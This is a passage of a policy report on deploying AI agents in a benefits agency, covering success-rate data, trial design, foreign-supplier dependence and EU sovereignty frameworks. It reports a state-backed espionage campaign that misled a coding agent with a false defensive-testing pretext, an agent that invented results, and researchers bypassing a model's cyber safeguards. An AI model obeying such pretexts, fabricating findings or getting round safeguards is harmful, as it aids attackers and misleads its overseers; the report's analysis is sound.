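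Companies that build models have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs a finished model.

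In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam uses such data to argue that test results greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons projected from test results are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

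The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam compares the companies' records with projections from a general capability index, because METR had not measured all of the models. The companies' staff also know their own systems, while METR's testers have little background on a task and may need up to ten times as long. A job that METR counts as two hours might therefore appear in company records as 15 minutes. A tenfold difference would still explain only part of a gap of 33 or 41 times. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more useful to the benefits agency, because it shows that a success rate for one office task may not apply to another in the same organisation. The benefits agent could be good at reading forms and poor at judging whether a discrepancy is innocent.

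### Anthropic's records of real use

Capability tests normally leave out the user, who may interrupt the agent or refuse to let it continue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people behave with real agents. The company examined whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. It also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) from customers who connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic could not follow those customers' agents through a whole job, so it judged each call separately. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data, and staff could not read the underlying records to check its work.

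Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. These times did not jump when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Elapsed time is a loose measure of autonomy because a faster model can do the same work in fewer minutes.

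The study also compared users by experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In 32 per cent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not measure how many mistakes users missed, so it cannot show whether those who stopped approving each action supervised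 the agent well enough.

Among the tool calls from other customers, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of calls for the most complex work and 87 per cent for the simplest. These figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, but Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

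These findings are hard to apply to government. The data come from one supplier, and nearly half of the sampled tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, up to April 2026, also covers only Claude Code. A programmer can check code by running it, but a caseworker has to go back to the documents to check whether a refusal was right. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, recommends that governments not require a person to approve every action. Its evidence comes mainly from people supervising their own projects, who have more reason to pay attention than a caseworker with a queue of other people's claims.

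The measurements are worth copying. If the benefits agency logs every approval, interruption and question from the first day, it can see whether its caseworkers are giving the agent more freedom than the rules were meant to allow.

### A state-sponsored group and a foreign agent

An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 gives a rare view of an agent doing most of the work for a state-sponsored group. Anthropic named the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that the group built a program around a commercial coding agent and told the model the work was defensive security testing. The model was American, so the group relied on a foreign supplier.

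The agent looked for weaknesses in about thirty organisations, broke into some of them, collected passwords, moved through their networks and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Unlike the agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026, it was doing what its operators wanted. But it overstated its findings and invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

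The 80 to 90 per cent figure is an estimate of how much work the group delegated and doesn't measure how much of it was correct. Only a small number of the campaign's intrusions succeeded. A few successes can be worthwhile for spies, who lose little when an attempt fails, but a benefits agency has to get nearly every claim right. The account also rests largely on Anthropic's own investigation and doesn't include a rate for the invented results, which may be more or less common in newer models.

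The benefits agent might show the same fault by noting that it had confirmed someone's income when it had never opened the record. The surrounding program can catch this error without a caseworker by comparing the agent's notes with the program's log of the records the agent fetched. The program cannot detect cases where the agent fetched the right record but misread it.

### Designing a trial on past claims

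The agency can estimate the agent's error rate on its own caseload by testing the agent on claims the agency has already closed. It should draw these at random from everything that arrived over the past year, including bad scans and claims that people later withdrew. If the supplier or the project team picks the cases, most are likely to be easy ones. A random sample of 300 would include about 75 refusals and reductions, but only about six claims from a group that makes up 2 per cent of claimants. To estimate the error rate for that group, the agency has to sample it separately, then weight it by its share of all claims when calculating the overall rate.

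The agent should work on copies of the registers as they stood when each claim came in, and should not be able to send real letters or make real payments. Staff also need to remove the original decision, later notes and any appeal result, since the agent could otherwise copy the answer. If a foreign supplier hosts the model, test claims still pass through its computers, so the agency needs the same legal basis for sending them as for live claims, or has to disguise the claimants' identities first.

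It is better to have caseworkers process the same 300 claims again by hand, without seeing the agent's work, than to compare the agent's work with the original decisions, some of which were wrong but never appealed. Two assessors then judge both versions of every claim without knowing which is the agent's, and a third settles any disagreement. Both versions should use the same template, because the agent's writing style could identify it. Before they start, the assessors should agree on what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong payment, a wrong refusal, a disclosure of personal details or a reason that the documents do not support.

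The caseworkers need 150 hours for this. The two assessors need another 200 hours if each spends 10 minutes on each of the 600 files. The total of 350 hours is a twelfth of the hours the agency's 30 caseworkers work in a month.

Suppose the assessors find nine claims that only the agent got wrong and 15 that only the caseworker got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still happen about three times in ten, so the agency could not yet claim that the agent was more accurate. It should also compare the kinds of error, since nine wrongful refusals may do more harm than 15 small overpayments.

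### Counting interventions and unnoticed errors

The agency needs to run the claims twice. In the first run nobody helps the agent, which gives its unaided error rate. In the second, caseworkers who have not seen the claims before take the roles in the permission table, and the agency records each time one of them answers a question, corrects something, rejects an action or takes over. The assessors then judge whether each intervention improved the result, because a caseworker can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

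This run also tests the staffing plan, which allowed three minutes for each of 6,000 monthly approvals. If each approval takes six minutes, the total rises from 300 hours to 600. Caseworkers then have 600 hours left for checking full grants instead of 900, enough for 1,200 claims rather than 1,800.

The most important figure is the number of errors that the agent and the caseworker both missed but the assessors found. A sample of 300 may contain too few errors to measure this, so the agency can plant some, such as a payslip with the wrong month. If caseworkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they have caught 80 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 90 per cent. The rate may also be lower in an ordinary week, because people tend to take more care when they know they are in a trial.

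### How small error rates add up

The benefits agent takes ten steps per claim. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a claim has a 90.4 per cent chance (0.99^10) of containing no error. The other 9.6 per cent amount to about 1,900 faulty claims a month. To get that below 200, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Some of those errors would do no harm, and a later step might correct others. But if the errors were spread evenly, about 1,260 of the faulty claims would be among the 13,200 full grants that nobody reads. The caseworkers would find about 170 more by redoing 1,800 grants, which would be enough to show that something is wrong but not to identify the faulty claims among the unread grants.

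Errors within a claim may well be correlated, because one bad scan can spoil several steps. At 99 per cent success, the agent makes about 2,000 faulty steps a month. These would affect only 200 claims if every bad claim had all ten steps wrong, and 2,000 if no claim had more than one error. The figure of 1,900, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case for this error rate. The possible correlation is a good reason to score whole claims in the trial, because the result will already include its effect.

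Simulated cyberattacks show the same difference between completing steps and completing whole tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test with 32 steps, in which the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, or 89 per cent of the way. Even the strongest model finished only six or seven attempts in ten. An attack usually stops when a step fails, so the operator knows, whereas a benefit claim with the wrong income in it can continue to payment.

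### What 300 claims without a wrong payment can show

Suppose the trial finds no wrong payments in 300 claims. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 1 per cent. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 200 wrong payments a month.

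If none of the tested claims went wrong, this limit is roughly three divided by the number tested. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, or 20 wrong payments a month, the agency would need about 3,000 claims without an error. Processing those by hand for comparison would take 1,500 hours, not counting assessment. If one of 300 tested claims led to a wrong payment, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent, or roughly 315 wrong payments a month.

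Correlation between claims weakens the result, unlike correlation between the steps of one claim. If the 300 claims came from 30 local offices, ten from each, those from the same office might share forms and scanning habits. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each office, statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, which is 1.9. The 300 claims would then be worth about 158 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1.9 per cent, or 380 wrong payments a month. Nguyen and Fithian make a similar allowance for METR's data, where the 228 tasks belong to 79 related families and repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result. For the same reason, running the agent ten times on the same 300 claims provides less evidence than testing it on 3,000 independent ones.

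A fault that affects one kind of claim is easy to miss. Suppose the agent always pays the wrong amount to people with a certain type of foreign pension, who make up 0.5 per cent of claimants. The fault would affect 100 people a month, but a random sample of 300 claimants would have a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. If the agency introduces a new form after the trial, the sample won't include any claims made on it. The agency can reduce this risk by having the agent process a few hundred of the newest claims alongside the caseworkers, without sending or paying anything, before the agent goes live.

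A trial of 300 claims is much better at revealing a broad change in the model. If a new version wrongly refused an extra 2 per cent of claims, as in the earlier example, the agency could expect six additional refusals if it repeated the trial on the same claims. The chance of seeing none is about 0.2 per cent. Caseworkers would only have to examine the claims whose outcome had changed. A model can give different answers to the same claim, so the agency should run the old version several times while it still can, to learn how much its decisions normally vary.

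## Mapping what a foreign supplier can see, change or switch off

The agency can compare an old version of its model with a new one only while the old one is still running. If the model is hosted, the supplier decides how long to keep the old version running, unless the contract specifies this. To find out what else depends on decisions made abroad, the agency can draw up a dependence map, a table that lists each layer of the system and who could read the claims, alter the results or stop the work.

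### Drawing the map

Each map covers the layers involved in a single task. The cloud is the software that shares out a data centre's machines among customers. Safety filters are separate programs that screen the text going into and out of a model and block what the supplier does not allow. Orchestration software is the program around the model. Identity systems check which people and programs, including the agent itself, may log in.

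The officials then work through the layers as follows:

1. Name the company behind each layer, its owner and its subcontractors.
2. Ask who could read, alter or stop the layer. Support every answer with a contract clause, a technical document or a test.
3. Note which states' laws bind each company.
4. Estimate the time from losing the layer to processing claims at the normal rate again.
5. In a test copy of the system, disconnect the outside services one at a time and see what stops.
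6. Date the map, and redo it when a supplier, owner or version changes.

Suppose the invented agency uses an American model. The model runs in a data centre that an American cloud company operates in the agency's own country. A local contractor wrote the orchestration software. Staff and the agent log in through a second American company's service. The replacement times in this map are also invented.

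| Layer | Who controls it | Read claims? | Alter results? | Stop the work? | Weeks to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designer, Asian factories | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only by withholding new chips | Over 52 |
| Data centre | Cloud company | Yes, with access to the machines | Unlikely | Yes | 16 |
| Cloud | Cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Weights | Model developer | No | Yes | Yes | 18 |
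| Updates | Model developer | No | Yes | Yes, by retiring a version | 18 |
| Safety filters | Model developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for single claims or the whole account | 18 |
| Orchestration software | Local contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | 26 |
| Identity systems | Second American company | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| Expert staff | Contractor's four engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they leave | 12 |

The login company is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with AI, but it could stop every claim by closing the agent's account. The safety filters are also easy to overlook. A supplier can tighten a filter without changing the model's weights, so a promise to keep the same model version may not cover such a change. If a new filter on violent content blocked claimants who described injuries from domestic abuse, caseworkers might mistake the block for a technical fault.

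Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but losing the supply of new ones would do the least harm in the short term because installed chips keep working. No single agency can do much about this dependence. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) cites EU analyses showing that the EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips.

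How long it takes to replace a cloud provider depends on what the agency rents. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) distinguishes between renting virtual computers, on which customers install their own software, and renting a platform with the provider's development tools. Moving software between companies' virtual computers is usually easier, because software that relies on one provider's tools may need rewriting.

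Officials tend to underestimate replacement times when they count only the technical work. Of the 18 weeks needed to replace the model, 12 are for buying a new one, three for adapting the orchestration software and three for repeating the trial on past claims. At 11,600 claims a month, the queue would reach about 48,000 before the new model started.

The map should also show which layers could fail together. The agency's three suppliers are separate companies, but all are American, so one US government order could affect all of them. A second American model would protect the agency against its first supplier's bankruptcy, but perhaps not against such an order.

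A map also goes out of date. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a model that starts under national control can gradually acquire foreign dependencies through updates, further training on users' feedback and connections to outside services.

### What American investigators can demand

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, and the company refused to hand them over. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communication and computing providers under American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* reports that Germany's interior ministry commissioned an opinion from the University of Cologne, which concluded that the Act covers data in EU data centres.

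Under the Act, American investigators normally need a warrant to get the contents of a foreign agency's files, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Intelligence agencies work under other laws, which the map should list separately. The customer may never learn of a disclosure, because a court can forbid the provider to mention it. An order may also conflict with Article 48 of the GDPR, which recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement. The provider may then have to break one of the two laws.

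A supplier can hand over only the data it has, so the agency needs to know how long it keeps prompts and answers. A supplier that promises not to train on them may still store them for a time to detect misuse or trace faults. The agency should ask about ordinary logs, text flagged by a safety filter, backups and subcontractors' copies, since each may have its own time limit.

If the supplier kept everything for 30 days, it would hold about 20,000 claims at any moment. It would also hold many copies of the same records, because the orchestration software usually sends the whole text again at each step. An income record from step 3 could go to the supplier several more times before the claim closed. The agency can reduce the number of copies by having the software remove each record once the agent no longer needs it.

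A court can override a supplier's deletion policy. In May 2025, a New York court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers who had arranged for the company to keep none of their data. Data is therefore safest if the supplier never stores it or, better still, never receives it. A gateway that removes names, like Ukraine's, helps, but a benefit claim that mentions a rare illness and a small town may still identify someone.

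### What local hosting and encryption keys prevent

Suppliers often respond to these worries by offering to keep data inside the customer's country, which can help an agency comply with rules on transferring personal data. However, as Singh and Sengupta note, a law that requires local storage does not stop a foreign company from managing or accessing the data. The CLOUD Act's coverage depends on who controls the data, so it still applies to data that an American company holds in a local data centre.

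Encryption offers more protection. Stanford HAI describes a Microsoft product that lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, leaving Microsoft with stored files it cannot read. But a model cannot normally work on encrypted text, so when the agent reads a claim, the software has to decrypt the file and send the model readable text. The agency's keys do not protect that text while it is in the memory of the supplier's computer.

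Confidential computing can narrow this gap. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and isolated from whoever runs the machine, and the agency checks the processor's digital proof of this before releasing a key. The agency then has to trust the chip designer, which is probably also foreign. The software inside the protected area must not copy the text elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Can the foreign supplier read a claim during processing? | Can it disclose stored files? | Can it stop the service? |
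|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's data centre in the agency's country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, and the agency holds the keys | Yes | Only in encrypted form | Yes |
| The same, with confidential computing | Not if the chip works as designed | Only in encrypted form | Yes |
| Domestic company runs the foreign technology | Not normally | Not normally | Not at once, but it can end updates |
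| System with no outside connection | No | No | Not at once, but it can end updates |

The last column shows that keys and confidential computing do not prevent a supplier from shutting down the service. The service also stops if the customer withdraws the keys. Protection against a shutdown comes from changing who operates the system.

### "Sovereign" products and the case for them

Stanford HAI found products on sale for all of these arrangements. In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu runs one on Microsoft's. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has built a European cloud that is separate from its global network and staffed only by EU residents. But AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so Stanford HAI considers it less well protected from American law than the French ventures. Stanford HAI also cites doubts about whether systems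 sold as disconnected really are.

Suppliers argue that their products give governments a good deal of control without cutting them off from the best technology. Microsoft and AWS promise to contest any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Nvidia offers the equipment and software for a country to own and run its own AI. OpenAI, by contrast, argues that most countries cannot realistically build independent models and are better off using its models, adapted to local needs.

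Stanford HAI accepts that many of these products keep public records in the country and give local developers their first access to powerful chips. The companies' promises to go to court are also useful, since a lawsuit might give an agency time to switch. But the companies would have to obey if they lost, and Stanford HAI reads the promises as an admission that technical controls do not take the companies out of American jurisdiction.

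Stanford HAI's main finding is that these products rearrange dependence more often than they remove it. This is easiest to see in what a customer would have to do to leave. Moving from Nvidia's chips to a rival's can require rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI's customers can run its models locally in some cases, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI also shelved a large data-centre project in Britain on its own initiative, so a supplier's change of plan can matter as much as a government's.

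The survey relies on public announcements and covers only some companies, so it is better evidence of what they offer than of how well their products work. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all funded Stanford HAI, and one of the brief's four authors consults for Google. The funding is unlikely to explain a finding those companies would not welcome, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the brief's advice that governments accept some dependence on American providers.

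The industry also objects to the cost. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimated that proposed EU rules on sovereign clouds would cost €115 billion over ten years. The European Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the think tank's study, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. The think tank attributes 69 per cent of the cost to redesigning and rewriting software. If that is right, it supports the suppliers' objection, but it also shows how hard it would be for European customers to leave them.

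A buyer learns very little from the label "sovereign." Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies selling sovereignty as a product may come to define the word on their own terms. A buyer can avoid this by setting the criteria first.

### The European Commission's framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is the most developed set of criteria of this kind. The Commission wrote it to buy cloud services for the EU's own institutions. It has eight objectives, and the Commission uses the same questions to give each bidder both an assurance level and a score.

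| Objective | Weight in the score | Examples of what the evaluators examine |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Where the decision-makers are; protection against a change of owner |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to laws such as the CLOUD Act or China's Cybersecurity Law |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the keys; where the AI models come from |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service alone; ease of moving away |
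| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of hardware and software; audit rights over suppliers |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards; rights to inspect and modify the software |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Control of logs; ability to patch without foreign suppliers |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use; reuse of equipment |

For each objective, the evaluators divide the bidder's points by the maximum and multiply the result by the weight. The score is the sum over all eight:

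Sovereignty Score = Σ (points for objective ÷ maximum points for objective) × weight of objective

For example, a bidder that earns 30 of the 40 points for its supply chain adds 0.75 × 20, or 15 percentage points, to its score.

A ministry should be cautious about copying these weights. The Commission gave legal and security matters only 10 per cent each partly because other parts of its tender already had strong safeguards for them. A ministry that copied the weights without having those safeguards would give legal matters too little weight. The environmental criteria concern long-term resilience to shortages of energy and materials. They may be worth having, but a bidder can earn five points for them without making the service any harder to switch off from abroad.

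The assurance levels, which the Commission calls SEALs, run from 0 to 4:

| Level | Law | Control by parties outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Entirely non-EU | Exclusive |
| SEAL-1 | EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce | Exclusive |
| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable | Indirect, with important dependencies |
| SEAL-3 | EU law is enforceable | Marginal |
| SEAL-4 | Only EU law applies | None, and no critical dependencies |

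Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. The buyer sets a minimum level, rejects offers below it, and uses the score to compare the rest. Evaluators also have to examine the contractor's subcontractors and suppliers. They ask 19 of the framework's 43 questions separately for every technical layer.

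The tender ended in April 2026 with four winners and a value of €180 million, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three winners that develop their own technology reached SEAL-3. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 with services from S3NS that run on Google's technology. Under the guidance, a SEAL-2 service that loses access to the underlying technology keeps running, which would give the customer time, but it gets no more updates or security patches and would become less safe every month.

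The benefits agency would probably reach SEAL-2 at most with any foreign-developed model, because the guidance requires AI designed in the EU for SEAL-3. The Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is not currently a useful level, since Europe depends on chips and other hardware from elsewhere. It also found that checking what bidders said about themselves took a lot of work.

The framework was designed for cloud services, so an agency has to add questions about the model. The criteria cover where a model was trained and whether the customer can audit its use, but they don't specifically cover who can tighten a safety filter or replace a model version, or how long a particular public service could keep running without the supplier.

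In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require public bodies throughout the EU to use a similar four-level scale. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the proposal covers AI systems that a provider hosts remotely, which would include the agency's model if the agency were in the EU. According to Digital Magazin, level 1 would require European data centres, level 2 would rule out a remote shutdown by a non-EU state, and level 3 would require a provider based and controlled in the EU. The Commission expects 70 per cent of government data to need only level 1, so most of it could remain with American companies and within reach of the CLOUD Act.

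Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, therefore expect the law to preserve the status quo more than change it. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two members of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal fear "label shopping" between countries, so they want accredited auditors to assess providers. Their November 2026 draft is not yet the Parliament's position.

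### Indices that measure countries

Officials may also come across national sovereignty indices, which answer a different question. Singh and Sengupta, two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, designed one to help governments decide how to spend public money. It combines data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and the fit with local languages and values (N), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

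S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N

The weights w add up to 1 and reflect a government's priorities. Spending raises each capacity, but with diminishing returns. Good data and computing also make it easier to build models, so the formula for M adds θ × D × C, where θ is the strength of that effect.

The planner then weighs sovereignty against openness to foreign technology, O. Openness brings benefits, g ln(1 + kO), that grow more slowly as it increases, while its risks rise steadily at a rate p. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ the government's sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is where one more unit adds as much benefit as risk:

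O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A government that worries more about exposure (a higher λ) should therefore choose less openness. This is a way of organising a policy argument, and the result depends on parameters nobody can observe directly.

An agency can't use the index to judge whether its own system is safe. With equal weights and θ = 0.5, a hypothetical country that scored 0.9 for data, computing and local fit would get 0.41 for M through the bonus and 0.78 overall, even if it spent nothing on models. Its benefits agency might still send every claim to a foreign company that could stop the service the same day.

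The Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also assesses countries. Stanford HAI cites it when noting that most efforts to adapt AI to local needs start from American open-weight models. A minister can use such an index to see where national capacity is limited, and perhaps which domestic suppliers an agency could turn to. The Commission's framework is more useful to the agency because it assesses a particular service from a particular provider. But no index or framework can replace the map, because two agencies can buy the same service and have very different numbers of caseworkers to fall back on.

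### Combining a score with minimum requirements

Adding up scores can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose officials score a bidder's system on the map's eight technical layers, leaving out staff, and give each layer equal weight. The system gets full marks on seven layers but zero on identity systems, because a foreign company could close the agent's account at once and no replacement is ready. Its total is 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5 per cent, so it would beat a rival that scored 80 per cent on every layer, even if no outsider could stop the rival's system at short notice.

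Unequal weights can still hide a serious weakness in one layer. With the Commission's weights, a bidder that got zero for legal sovereignty and full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the layer scores together, handles a true zero better because the total is also zero. But if the bidder got 10 per cent for legal sovereignty and full marks for the other seven layers, its geometric mean would still be 75 per cent.

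The agency should therefore apply its minimum requirements first and use the score only to rank the offers that meet them. It can take the minimums from the map:

- **Stopping:** for any layer that an outsider can stop, the replacement time must be no longer than the public task can wait.
- **Reading:** no outsider may be able to read data that the law forbids the agency to disclose to it.
- **Altering:** the agency must be able to detect a change in the model or its filters, and process claims another way while it tests the change.

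Officials should set the minimums and the weights before they see any offers, and publish the result for each layer beside the total. They should set minimums only for failures that would stop the task or expose people's data, because missing a minimum even slightly rules out an offer, however good the rest of it is.

The first requirement allows the agency to use a foreign model if it can replace the model in time. Suppose the agency decides it can tolerate a queue of 2,900 claims. The queue would reach that size after about a week without the agent, so the agency must be able to replace every layer that an outsider can stop within a week. The present system fails this requirement because even the login service would take six weeks to replace. A standby login service would fix that layer, and a tested fallback model could do the same for the weights, updates and filters if no order could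 stop both models.

If no offer meets the minimums, the agency can give the agent less of the work, or keep more caseworkers so that the task can wait longer. With 50 caseworkers, for example, the queue would take about two weeks to reach 2,900. An agency that goes ahead anyway should record which requirement the system fails and which official accepted the risk.

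## How a state can lose access to a foreign model

The official who accepts that risk needs some idea of how an outsider might stop a model, how much warning the agency would get and how long the interruption would last. In the clearest case so far, a US government order in June 2026 cut off every user of one Anthropic model for 19 days.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software.

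US officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened criminal charges.

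The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account may show an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also come through customers' own software, which anyone may be using. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

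On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick issued a letter exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were US organisations, so the exemption did not help foreign governments, and the letter did not mention Fable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

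The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos took longer to reach organisations abroad. Later in July, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* still described it as limited to approved US institutions.

Fable also returned with a stricter safety filter. Anthropic says the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agency that resumed work on 1 July would therefore have had a slightly different system from the one it had tested, and Opus 4.8 might have handled some of its requests.

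### The reported reason and Anthropic's objection

The government did not publish the letter, which Anthropic said gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that officials feared the bypass would let people use the model without restriction to find unknown vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

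Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing of the kind. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

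Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake, and there are other explanations. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Some commentators suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

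Hoefer describes two principles the government could have been following, and a foreign customer would want to know which. Under the first, the government would restrict a model only when it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Such restrictions would be rare, and the reason for each would disappear as rival models caught up. Under the second, the government would restrict any model with a dangerous capability, which could cover nearly all the leading models. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second principle, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread.

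The controls ended after Anthropic blocked the technique, but that outcome fits both principles, so it doesn't settle the question. Lutnick described a much broader aim than fixing one bypass when he wrote, according to Bove (2026), that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

### What limited the damage

Fable had been public for only three days when the letter arrived. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that few institutions depended on either model in their operations. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a benefits agency still using an older Claude model it had tested would have noticed no change.

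An agency whose software automatically switched to the newest model could have lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such systems are especially exposed. It also advises customers to look for indirect uses, such as a contractor's tool that calls the model under another name.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. But the case provides little evidence of what happens when a government loses a model it uses every day. It better shows how quickly a government can act, since the United States went from a private letter to a worldwide shutdown in one evening.

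### How an export rule reached a hosted model

The Export Administration Regulations govern US exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Exporters can normally check the published rules to see whether they need a licence. BIS can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and this requirement can take effect immediately.

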